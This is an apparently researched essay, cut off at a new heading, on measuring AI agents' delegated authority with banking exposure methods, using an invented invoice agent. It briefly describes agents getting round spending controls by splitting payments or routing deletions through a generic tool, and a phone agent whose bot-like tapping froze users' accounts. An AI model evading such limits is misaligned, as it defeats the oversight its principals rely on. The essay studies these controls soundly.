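# Measuring the authority delegated to AI agents with exposure methods from derivatives

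## Delegated authority and the vocabulary of derivatives exposure

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model pursues a task by taking actions as well as producing text. Companies now let agents pay suppliers, change records, deploy code and sign commitments. An agent's delegated authority is the set of consequential actions that it can take, and has permission to take, on behalf of a person or organisation, whether or not it ever takes them. To keep this authority within bounds, a company needs a way to measure it. The agent's actions last month are easy to count, but they are a poor guide to the harm its permissions would allow next month.

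Banks met a similar difficulty with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a currency. The face value of a derivative is usually far larger than the amount either party could lose on it. As these markets grew, banks and their supervisors developed methods for estimating a realistic loss from the face value and for setting limits on that estimated loss. During 2026 researchers began to apply the same methods to agents. Most of their proposals rest on simulations or small trials, and the field has no standard metric yet.

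### Models, tools and permissions

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. The model alone can only produce text. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes an agent as "a model embedded in a loop with tools", and the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides that loop into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Separate software, called the harness, runs the loop. When the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format (pay invoice 118, amount $2,400), the harness passes the request to the payment system and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step.

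A permission is a setting outside the model that determines which tool calls go through. A sentence in the agent's instructions telling it never to pay more than $5,000 does not itself block a larger payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) accepts that such instructions can usefully steer behaviour, but says they do not set an enforceable boundary on their own. Anyone measuring authority has good reason to count only enforced limits, because a model that has gone wrong may well have stopped following its instructions.

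The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and who bears the loss. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, start from the premise that no automated system generates its own authority. A principal grants some of the authority it holds, usually for a limited time or task, and can withdraw it. Bucci and Lu add that credentials and access settings record the grant more crudely than the principal intended, often without its purposes and conditions. A setting that allows payments to approved suppliers, for example, may not stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice. For measurement, the agent's authority is therefore whatever the settings allow, which can be more than anyone meant to grant.

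### An invented invoice agent

Imagine a company whose accounts department runs an invoice agent. The company, the agent and all the figures are invented. The agent may:

- read up to 10,000 records a day;
- pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 a time and 40 times a day, which comes to at most $200,000 a day;
- change the bank details that the company keeps for its suppliers, which it rarely does;
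- delete invoice records, which a backup keeps for 30 days.

Staff pay the same suppliers a further $150,000 a day themselves, using the bank details on file.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what the agent can do. The model behind the invoice agent could compose a valid request to pay a supplier $50,000, but the payment system would refuse it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a research agent that can construct a correct request to a stockbroker but has no permission to place the order. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare this to an employee who may be able to do a job but still has to ask first. Their framework, from ExxonMobil, grades an agent on two five-step scales, one for its capability and one for the autonomy the company allows it. They apply it to a working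 data engineering agent whose allowed autonomy is lower than its capability.

Ability and permission are separate only where access checks enforce the difference. Bucci and Lu warn that where those checks are missing or patchy, systems act up to the limit of what they can do. Delegated authority requires both ability and permission, so a company that installs a more able model can enlarge its agent's authority without changing any settings, though a better model adds no authority where permission is missing. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, gives the example of a read-only investigator that becomes more capable when it starts choosing its own diagnostic queries but gains no write access.

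Autonomy is how long the agent acts without review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a choice that developers make separately from capability, with levels that run from a user who operates the agent throughout to a user who only observes it. One of its examples is a highly autonomous agent that runs in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator. The invoice agent could have the same permissions whether a clerk approves each payment or only skims a weekly report.

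Evaluations have not always separated autonomy from capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it for impact and oversight, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent on test tasks. But even a sound autonomy level can omit how much is at stake. The middle level in Zheng and colleagues' scheme covers agents that carry out multi-step tasks under supervision. Such an agent might handle payments of fifty dollars or five million.

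Authority held is everything the agent's permissions and abilities allow, and authority exercised is the part the agent uses. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) shows how the authority granted to an agent affects a bank's responsibilities. A credit agent that only summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a person. If the bank lets the agent deny the loan, the bank must be able to explain and defend the denial, even though the model may be the same.

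Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes the state of its surroundings. This test works for payments and deletions but less well for reading, which can lead to a leak of 10,000 records without changing anything in the database. A measure of potential harm therefore has to count reading as consequential too.

The distinction between held and exercised authority also matters for evidence. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* grades each system by the strongest thing it did during evaluation without a new human decision, and sets aside what the architecture might permit. That convention suits a review of published results, but a principal worried about future losses has to look at the authority held. The invoice agent may go a year without changing a supplier's bank details and still be able to change them.

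### A swap, its notional amount and its exposure

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange streams of payments over a set period. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter, 2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives the example of a company that has borrowed $10 million at a floating interest rate and fears that the rate will jump. The company agrees to pay a fixed rate to its counterparty, a bank, and to receive the floating rate in return.

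Suppose both rates start at 4% and the floating rate then rises to 5%. Each year the company owes the bank $400,000 and the bank owes the company $500,000, so the bank pays the company the $100,000 difference, which covers the extra interest on the loan.

The $10 million is the swap's notional amount, the face value on which the parties calculate their payments, and it never changes hands. In most currency derivatives the parties do exchange the notional amount, and in a credit default swap, which protects a lender against a borrower's failure to pay, it is the possible payout. How far the face value exceeds the possible loss therefore depends on the kind of contract.

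The market value of the swap is what a party would have to pay to replace it, and it starts at zero. If the floating rate reaches 5% with five years left, and the market expects it to stay there, the company would have to pay a fixed 5% on a new swap. The existing swap therefore saves the company $100,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, five years of those savings are worth about $433,000 today.

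Now suppose that the bank defaults, meaning that it fails to make the payments it owes. The company loses a contract worth $433,000, and this is its current exposure: what it would lose if the counterparty defaulted today, before any recovery. Had the floating rate fallen to 3% instead, the contract would be a burden to the company, and the bank's default would cost it nothing. For a single contract with value V to the party in question,

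current exposure = max(V, 0).

Current exposure describes only one day. Rates can move further before a default, so banks also estimate potential future exposure (PFE), a high quantile of the possible exposure at a later date.

### The world market at three sizes

The whole over-the-counter market, where parties deal directly with one another instead of on an exchange, shows the same shrinkage. BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025) put the notional amount at $846 trillion and the gross market value at $21.8 trillion. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), from the derivatives industry's trade body ISDA, extends the BIS data to the end of 2025 and adds credit exposure.

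| Measure | What it adds up | End of 2025 | Share of notional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notional amount | Face value of all open contracts | $844.6 trillion | 100% |
| Gross market value | Replacement value of all open contracts, whichever party they favour | $22.8 trillion | 2.7% |
| Gross credit exposure | Market value after netting | $3.4 trillion | 0.4% |

Replacing face value with market value reduces the total from $844.6 trillion to $22.8 trillion. Netting, which offsets gains and losses with the same counterparty so that only the balance is at risk, then removes 85.3% of that, leaving $3.4 trillion of gross credit exposure. *Introduction to the BIS derivatives statistics* (Gruić, Son and von Peter, 2025) explains that "gross" means before netting when applied to market value, but before collateral (the cash or securities that parties hand over as a guarantee) when applied to credit exposure.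 ISDA reports that leading firms held $1.6 trillion of collateral against contracts outside clearing houses at the end of 2025. That figure covers a different group of firms, so it should not be subtracted from the $3.4 trillion, but the amount without any protection was clearly smaller than $3.4 trillion.

The ratios between the three measures are not fixed. During 2025 the notional amount rose by 20.7%, gross market value by 29.5% and gross credit exposure by 13.2%, although a wider set of reporting dealers and a weaker dollar affect the comparison. For interest rate contracts in dollars, the notional amount grew by 8.9% while market value fell slightly. A bank therefore cannot calculate its own exposure by taking 0.4% of its notional amount.

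The notional amount can even rise as risk falls. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* notes that traders often offset an over-the-counter position by entering a new contract in the opposite direction. Both contracts then count towards the total. The number of actions in an agent's log can also rise as risk falls. An invoice agent that checks a supplier's details before every payment performs more actions than one that skips the check, but is probably safer.

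### Default, loss and the tail

Exposure gives the amount at stake and leaves open how likely the loss is. Banks combine the two with three quantities, which Nagaraj and Lee set out before adapting them to agents. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the counterparty defaults within a stated period. Loss given default (LGD) is the fraction of the exposure that the creditor does not recover. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount at risk when the default comes, including a share of any commitments that the counterparty has not yet drawn on; that share is the conversion factor. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss:

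EL = PD × LGD × EAD.

If the bank in the swap example has a 1% chance of defaulting within the year, the exposure is still $433,000 at default, and the company would recover 40% of it, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.6 × $433,000, or about $2,600. Nagaraj and Lee build a corresponding measure for agents from the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its blast radius, meaning the money, records or systems the action can reach.

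A company that could not survive losing $260,000 needs to know more than its average loss of $2,600, because it would lose the full $260,000 if the bank defaulted. Risk managers therefore also look at the tail of the distribution. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the level that losses exceed only with a stated small probability. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the cases beyond that level. In an example with 100 equally likely outcomes, the mildest 95 have losses of up to $10,000, and the other five cost $20,000, $30,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $800,000. The VaR at the 95% level is $10,000 and the ES is $200,000. The $800,000 loss accounts for most of the ES but does not affect the VaR.

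### What the invoice agent holds

These terms fit the invoice agent only loosely. The company is the party at risk. Instead of defaulting, the agent fails by using its permissions in ways that harm the company, either through error or because someone has manipulated it. The closest match to a notional amount is the payment ceiling of $200,000 a day.

That figure probably overstates what the company could lose on the agent's own payments, because they can go only to approved suppliers, many of whom would return a mistaken payment. But it is too low as a measure of everything the agent could do. Changing bank details moves no money, so it adds nothing to the ceiling, yet a few changes could send the staff's own payments of $150,000 a day to a thief until somebody noticed. Deleting invoices costs little while the backup lasts but may cost a great deal after 30 days, and the 10,000 records have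 no agreed price.

The face value of a derivative usually overstates the amount that could be lost. The obvious face value for an agent can be too high or too low, so scaling it down would not correct it, and no market quotes a replacement value for a permission. Nagaraj and Lee judge that banking's governance routines apply to agents almost unchanged and that the structure of the expected-loss breakdown also applies, but that the capital banks hold against losses has no counterpart. Exposure accounting translates positions or permissions into amounts that someone could lose. Whether the company can use it to measure how much authority this agent holds depends on how much of the method still applies.

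## From counting actions to weighting them

Each day, the invoice agent can read 10,000 records and make 40 payments of up to $5,000 each. The payments are 0.4% of its actions but account for all $200,000 of its payment authority. Doubling the reading allowance would cut that share of actions to 0.2%, and a manager watching the percentage might think the agent had become safer. The company could also raise the limit on each payment to $50,000, which would let the agent pay out $2 million a day without changing the number of actions.

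Counting actions treats reading a record and making a $5,000 payment as equal. A risk weight scales an action or a position by how harmful it could be, and several researchers have now published weights for agents. Finding numbers that people other than their author have a reason to accept is harder than designing weights that put payments above reads.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Anthropic's model, Claude, classify them. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, behind 80%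 of the calls, and some human involvement in 73%. The 73% is an upper bound because the researchers found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

The 0.8% is a share of calls, so it depends heavily on what other calls are in the sample. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering. A coding agent that edits one file 200 times adds 200 calls, most of them easy to undo, while an agent that sends a legal notice adds one. Claude also could not distinguish real financial trades from tests. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex.

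In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied tools instead of calls. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. To check the model's labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model on 81% of them.

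Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a downloaded server may contain tools that nobody ever uses.

The gap between 65% and 0.8% comes partly from definitions, since editing a file counts as an action but can usually be reversed. It also reflects the difference between the authority agents have and the authority they use. If a company installs a payment tool and seldom uses it, the tool adds to Stein's total on the day of installation but adds almost nothing to Anthropic's. A principal can learn more about what an agent could do from its tools than from its past actions, but a list of tools still puts one that creates calendar entries in the same category as one that makes bank transfers.

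Stein tried to separate them by matching each tool to an occupation. In a US Department of Labor survey, workers rate how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools matched occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance was an exception. Its high-stakes occupations had more action tools than expected from the general pattern, and the number of servers that could execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But an occupation is a coarse guide to what a tool can do, so a useful weight has to be based on the action itself. The medical tools in the collection, for example, could process images but could not authorise prescriptions.

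### A common unit for swaps

The headline total for interest rate swaps had a similar defect. It added up notional amounts, so a three-month swap counted as much as a thirty-year swap with the same face value, although a change in interest rates barely affects the value of the short one. In 2018 economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, proposed a replacement called Entity-Netted Notionals (ENNs).

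*US Commodity Futures Trading Commission Proposes New Measure* (2018), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the calculation in three steps. The analyst first converts every swap into the amount of five-year swap that carries the same interest rate risk, then offsets opposite positions in the same currency between each pair of parties, and finally adds up what remains.

With five years left, the $10 million swap from the earlier example gained about $433,000 when the floating rate rose by one percentage point. It would have gained about $95,000 with one year left and about $772,000 with ten years left. In five-year equivalents, therefore, $10 million of one-year swap counts as about $2.2 million, and $10 million of ten-year swap as about $17.8 million.

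Conversion has to come before netting. Suppose the company pays a fixed rate to a bank on $10 million for ten years and receives a fixed rate from the same bank on $10 million for one year. At face value the two swaps cancel out, but in five-year equivalents the company has a position of about $15.6 million.

On 15 December 2017 the notional amount was $179 trillion, according to Finadium, a consultancy that republished the abstract of the economists' paper. Conversion reduced this to $109 trillion, and netting reduced it further to $15 trillion, about 8% of the original figure. The journal version, *Risk Transfer with Interest Rate Swaps* (Baker, Haynes and colleagues, 2021), gives a higher notional amount, $231 trillion, but a lower ENN total, $13.9 trillion. The CFTC extended the method to credit default swaps and currency derivatives and published updates roughly every quarter. The latest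 on its page is for the third quarter of 2022.

ENNs measure how much interest rate risk parties have passed to one another, not what a party would lose if its counterparty defaulted. They are still a good precedent for weighting because the weights are based on more than the analyst's opinion. Every swap in a currency responds to interest rates, and the strength of that response can be calculated from market prices. A payment, a deleted invoice and a leaked record have no such factor in common, so anyone who weights an agent's actions has to choose a common unit as well as the weights.

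### Seven classes of action

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, first assigns every action to exactly one of seven classes, based on five properties recorded in the tool's technical specification. Three are yes-or-no properties: whether the action moves money, whether it binds an outside party that the system does not control, and whether the system can reverse the change. The fourth is whether the action leaves stored data alone, only adds to it, or overwrites or removes it. The fifth is the sum of money involved, which Chen compares with a cap that the contract fixes in advance.

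The table lists the classes in the order in which the tests apply. An action goes into the first class whose test it meets.

| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds an outside party | Emailing a customer, filing a compliance report |
| Large payment | Moves money above the cap | Issuing a refund |
| Small payment | Moves money up to the cap | Issuing a coupon |
| Destructive change | Overwrites or removes data, with no way back | Deleting a whole database table |
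| Modification | Overwrites or removes data, reversibly | Updating an address |
| Addition | Only adds data | Saving an internal note |
| Read-only | Leaves stored data unchanged | Viewing an order |

External commitments come first because Chen considers an obligation to a third party harder to insure than a loss of money. A wire transfer that also notifies the vendor therefore counts as an external commitment, whatever its size. The tests ignore tool names, so giving a dangerous tool a mild name does not change its category. In one of Chen's tests, an account-archiving tool with a hard-delete setting was still classified as a destructive change.

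Actions in the same class can have different weights. Chen's wider system, for example, charges different amounts against a reserve budget for a $5,000 refund and a $50,000 refund, even when both fall in the same class. It charges nothing for reads, additions and small payments, so the cap on what counts as small matters a great deal. The invoice agent makes 40 payments of $5,000 a day. These are large payments if the cap is $1,000, but if the cap is $5,000 they are all small and the whole $200,000 passes without a charge.

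The classes also understate the risk of the agent's most dangerous permission, which is changing a supplier's bank details. The change moves no money and the company can restore the old account number, so it counts as a modification, in the same class as correcting an address. The reversibility test covers the record but not the payments that staff send to the wrong account before someone corrects it.

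### A scale of irreversibility

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a number for use in pricing insurance. The main component is irreversibility, α, which runs from 0 to 1. Reading, searching and trial runs score 0.00, an edit to a file whose earlier versions the system keeps scores 0.10, and a database insert with rollback scores 0.20. Writing to a file without saved versions scores 0.60, a deletion with a way to restore the data 0.70, an email or other outside message 0.80, a committed financial transaction 0.90, and a permanent deletion or wipe 1.00. Xu and colleagues advise companies to override these defaults where backups, transaction logs or approval steps change what staff can undo.

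Besides the blast radius (β), three more quantities enter the score. Uncertainty (γ) is how unsure the agent appears to be, timing (δ) reflects when in the session the action comes, and attribution (ε) is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. The score of an action is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε),

where σ is a function that compresses the blast radius into a range below 1, and the four weights add up to 1. They vary by type of work:

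| Quantity | Financial work | Coding | Documents | Web and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Timing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Attribution | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Because α multiplies everything else, it works as a gate. An action with an irreversibility of zero scores zero, whatever the other quantities are.

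Xu and colleagues illustrate the score with a coding agent that repairs the way a program reads dates and then converts a live customer database to the new format. The agent takes ten steps. Eight of them only read, test or verify, and score 0. The edit to the program scores 0.081. The database conversion has an irreversibility of 0.90, and with the coding weights its score is

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621.

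The average over the ten steps is only 0.070, because the harmless steps dilute the dangerous one. To limit the dilution, Xu and colleagues weight the average at 60% and the tail of worst steps at 40%, which gives the session a score of 0.290. Here they count only the conversion as the tail. Elsewhere in the paper, the tail is the worst fifth of a session. For this session, that would be two steps averaging 0.351, and the score would be 0.183. The choice of tail affects the result more than most of the weights do.

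### The scale and the invoice agent

Matching the invoice agent's permissions to the scale takes some judgement. The nearest entries are probably these:

| Permission | Nearest entry on the scale | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Read | 0.00 |
| Pay a supplier | Committed financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Change bank details | Database insert with rollback | 0.20 |
| Delete an invoice, while the backup lasts | Delete with restore path | 0.70 |
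| Delete an invoice, once the backup has expired | Permanent delete | 1.00 |

The scale corrects the distortion in the original count. If the company multiplies each action by its irreversibility, the 10,000 reads add nothing and the 40 payments add 36, so payments rise from 0.4% of the total to 100%.

However, by leaving reads out of the score, the gate also leaves out the risk of a leak. To copy all 10,000 records to a stranger, the agent would have to send a message as well as read the records, and that message would score at most 0.80 no matter how many records it contained. If the agent's answers reach outsiders by a route that does not count as an action, the leak scores zero.

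A change of bank details cannot score above 0.20, even if it diverts every payment staff make that day. The record can be reversed but the redirected money may not be recoverable, so a careful analyst might rate the change at 0.90, like the payments it affects. The scale leaves that decision to the analyst. Deletion raises a different problem because its weight can change over time. An invoice the agent deletes on 1 March scores 0.70 until the end of the month and then 1.00, without further action by anyone.

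The score also barely changes with the scale of an action. σ(β) is 0.5 when the blast radius is zero and cannot exceed 1, so with the financial weights, increasing the blast radius can raise a payment's score by at most 0.09. Xu and colleagues account for money later, through the value of the assets that the customer exposes. A company that adopted only the action scores would hardly distinguish a $50 payment from a $5,000 one.

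### Taking the highest of three scores

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose a risk score that handles reading better. They rate an action on the confidentiality of the data it touches, on its irreversibility and on the scope of its effects, and take the highest of the three ratings:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope).

Reading supplier records that contain bank details would score high on confidentiality, which is enough to make the overall score high. By design, the score measures only how bad the harm could be, not how likely it is. Its weakness is that an action rated 0.9 on confidentiality and zero on the other two dimensions gets the same score as one rated 0.9 on all three.

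Shi and colleagues then divide a measure of trust by this risk score and allow the action only if the ratio is high enough. They test this on an incident from December 2025, in which an AI agent built into a phone reportedly got its users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen. The agent was trying to buy tickets by tapping the screen faster than a human could, and the apps flagged it as a bot. They set trust in the user's instruction at 1.0, trust in the tool at 0.9 and trust in the tapping pattern at 0.2. They set the risk at 0.9 because the apps handle payments. The ratio is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, so the phone would have blocked the taps.

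With these numbers, no agent could pass the test in a payment app. Even with every trust score at its maximum of 1, a risk of 0.9 gives a ratio of 1.11, below the required 1.2. This may be stricter than Shi and colleagues intended.

### Who sets the weights

Xu and colleagues say they based their weights on the economics of each type of work and the needs of people who settle claims, with only limited statistical fitting. Attribution accounts for half of the financial score because an insurer must establish that the agent caused a loss before paying for it. The weights therefore make a payment look safer when the logs are poor. But a principal loses the same $5,000 whether or not the logs can prove who sent it, and poor logs may even make the loss harder to recover.

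Scores from different sources can rank the same kinds of actions in opposite orders. When Claude rated the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10 for Anthropic's study, calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and calls that traded cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. On the irreversibility scale, the record retrieval would get 0.00 and the trades 0.90. Some of the trades may have been simulations, which would justify a lower rating, and Anthropic treats the ratings as comparisons rather than precise measurements. Even so, a company's choice of weights would determine whether it worried more about its trading agent or its records agent.

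Xu and colleagues had a second expert check the labels on 300 coding sessions, and 295 were left unchanged. But the expert saw the suggested labels first, which makes agreement more likely. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the estimated loss was rated fully acceptable in only 53.7% of cases and at least partly acceptable in the rest. The audit suggests that the labels are plausible but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, cannot show that the dollar amounts are right.

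Banks have far more data on losses than anyone has for agents, and they still disagree about weights. Under the rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results and holds capital in proportion to the total. Large banks may calculate many of the weights with their own models. The Committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large banks assessed the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%.

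Two banks with the same loans could thus report quite different levels of safety. The banks' agreement on order is encouraging for anyone who only wants to rank agents by risk, but it may not carry over to agents, because the banks had decades of defaults to learn from.

### Whether the scores can be multiplied

The irreversibility scale rates a restorable deletion at 0.70 and an unversioned file write at 0.60. Most people would accept that order, but no measurement shows that the deletion is one-sixth more irreversible. Numbers that are meaningful only for their order are ordinal, and multiplying them can produce rankings that depend on the arbitrary gaps between them.

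Suppose the bracketed factors in the formula come to 0.50 for a deletion and 0.60 for a file write. The deletion scores 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 and the file write scores 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, so the file write ranks as more dangerous. Raising the deletion's weight from 0.70 to 0.75 preserves the order of the scale, since it stays between the file write at 0.60 and the outside message at 0.80. But the deletion then scores 0.375 and ranks first. Two analysts who agree about which actions are harder to undo could therefore give the company opposite advice about which is more dangerous.

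An action that rates higher than another on every quantity will score higher however the analyst spaces the scales, and reads will stay at zero. The spacing can change the ranking only when one action is worse than another in some respects and better in others, but those are the comparisons for which a company most needs a score.

Taking the highest rating instead of multiplying the ratings avoids some of the difficulty, since it only requires judging that, say, a 0.7 for confidentiality is as bad as a 0.7 for scope. Shi and colleagues lose that advantage when they divide trust by risk, because a ratio, like a product, depends on the spacing between ratings.

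The expected-loss formula that banks use also multiplies its terms, which is valid because they are a probability, a fraction and an amount of money. An irreversibility score could be included in the multiplication if it measured something countable. For example, a company might record what fraction of the money in mistaken payments it failed to recover. If it recovered $30,000 of every $100,000, the weight for payments would be 0.70, and anyone could check that figure against the accounts.

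### When weights become targets

When weights determine what an agent may do, people, and sometimes agents, have a reason to look for actions with lower weights. Chen tested this by presenting the same economic exposure in different forms. The system refused a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of $675 and the budget was only $500. It released ten $50 coupons, also worth $500 in total, without setting aside any reserve, because each coupon fell within the cap on small payments.

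Chen's remedy was to add up the payments to one customer over a period and price the total at 1.5 times the amount above $50. The ten coupons then need 1.5 × $450 = $675, the same as the refund, and the system prices the whole bundle before it releases the first coupon. For the invoice agent, a cap on each separate payment would have the same flaw, because the agent could settle a $50,000 invoice in ten parts of $5,000 without making a large payment.

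Another test used a general-purpose tool that passes database commands as text. The system treated a call to this tool as an ordinary external commitment and required a $230 reserve. The command was to delete a table, which would have required $1,000 through the proper tool, and the deletion went through. Chen fixed this by having the system inspect the command before setting the reserve.

That remedy is harder to apply to a web browser, where the effect of a click depends on the page. A fixed weight for "click" would be too high for a search page and far too low for a payment page. Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those for controlling browsers and computers, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and that 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. As agents do more of their work through such tools, a list of weighted tools becomes a less useful measure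 of their authority.

Banking regulators have a partial answer to risk weights that are wrong or that banks have learned to exploit. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel rules have included a leverage ratio, which requires a bank's core capital to be at least 3% of its total exposure, regardless of risk weights. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets, with an average weight of 20% under its own models. A capital requirement of 10% of the weighted total would be $20 billion, but the leverage ratio requires $30 billion, so the bank must hold $30 billion. If the average weight were 50%, the weighted requirement would be $50 billion and the leverage ratio would have no effect.

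The company could similarly protect itself with a few unweighted daily ceilings, such as $200,000 of payments and three changes of bank details. The ceiling on bank details would matter most, because it would hold even if the weight of 0.20 was seriously wrong. But unweighted ceilings can also encourage risk-taking. A bank at its leverage limit has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones, since both count equally toward the limit. Likewise, staff limited to three changes a day through the agent might use them for the largest suppliers.

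### Crude weights and plain counts

A defender of weights can reply that counting actions also weights them, because it gives every action a weight of 1. Counting therefore treats reading a record as just as harmful as paying $5,000, which hardly anyone believes. On this view, a company cannot avoid weighting, and rough weights that put actions in a sensible order should work better than equal ones.

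The evidence for that reply is modest. Xu and colleagues tested how well their score, a formula built by experts, ranked 5,000 coding sessions by operational danger. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.637. A simple statistical model did slightly better, at 0.658. It used only which tools appeared in a session, with each tool's weight fitted to data, so it was close to a weighted count. A neural network that used the whole sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues still prefer their own score because a customer or a claims adjuster can see how it is calculated.

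In a simulation, Xu and colleagues also removed the components of the score one at a time. Removing irreversibility lowered the rank correlation between the estimated and true risk of failure from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than removing blast radius or uncertainty caused. A high correlation was almost guaranteed because the simulation generated these components from the true risk. The result is therefore weak evidence about real agents, but it suggests that a company with time to assess only one property should start with irreversibility.

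Many decisions don't need a full set of weights. Suppose the company is choosing between its present agent, with 10,000 reads and 40 payments a day, and an alternative with 2,000 reads and 80 payments. The alternative allows 8,000 fewer reads and 40 more payments, so it is more dangerous if one payment matters more than 200 reads, even though it looks about five times safer by count. At $5,000 a payment, the alternative is more dangerous if the leak of a single record would cost the company less than $25.

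If the records are old invoices for stationery, a leak would almost certainly cost less than $25 a record, and giving a payment a weight of 0.85 or 0.90 would not change the answer. If they contain medical details or bank passwords, a leak could easily cost more than that, and the alternative that looked safer by count would actually be safer.

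## Expected harm, and why its factors rise together

The banks' expected-loss formula needs no arbitrary scores, because it multiplies the probability of default, the share of the exposure lost and the exposure in money:

EL = PD × LGD × EAD.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) also applies the formula to a whole portfolio of loans, with PD as the share of borrowers who default within a year. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, 2% of its borrowers default each year, and it loses 40% of what they owe. Its expected loss is $800,000 a year. Banks treat such losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through interest rates and provisions. They hold capital for the years when losses are much larger.

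Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, propose a counterpart for agents:

EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR.

Expected harm (EH) is the probability of a harmful action, times the severity given harm, times the blast radius. It covers one kind of harm in one episode, which is a bounded stretch of work such as a customer session or a day of payments.

### The three factors

The first factor starts from the hazard, h, which is the chance that any single step is harmful. An agent gets through one step safely with probability 1 − h, and through T steps with probability (1 − h)^T, provided that the hazard stays the same and the steps are independent. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore

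PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

Severity is the magnitude of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can recover:

SGH = magnitude × (1 − ψ).

Recoverability, ψ, is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. If staff notice 80% of mistaken payments in time and get the money back for 75% of those, ψ is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The blast radius corresponds to exposure at default. Nagaraj and Lee want it to reflect what an action could reach under stress, including permissions that normally go unused, much as a bank's conversion factor allows for credit that borrowers have not yet drawn. Magnitude and blast radius cannot both be in dollars, because their product would then be in square dollars. For the invoice agent, the simplest choice is to measure the blast radius in dollars and set the magnitude to 1, which assumes that a harmful action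 puts all the money within reach at risk.

Suppose each of the agent's 40 daily payments has a hazard of 0.001. The probability of at least one harmful payment in a day is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. If one $5,000 payment is at stake, the expected harm is 0.039 × 0.4 × $5,000, or about $78 a day. If the whole day's $200,000 is at stake, the expected harm is about $3,100 a day.

How the agent fails determines which figure is closer. A misread invoice affects one payment, but if the first error also corrupts every later payment that day, an average of about 21 payments go wrong and the expected harm is about $1,600. The hazard is the same in all three cases.

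### What happens in longer runs

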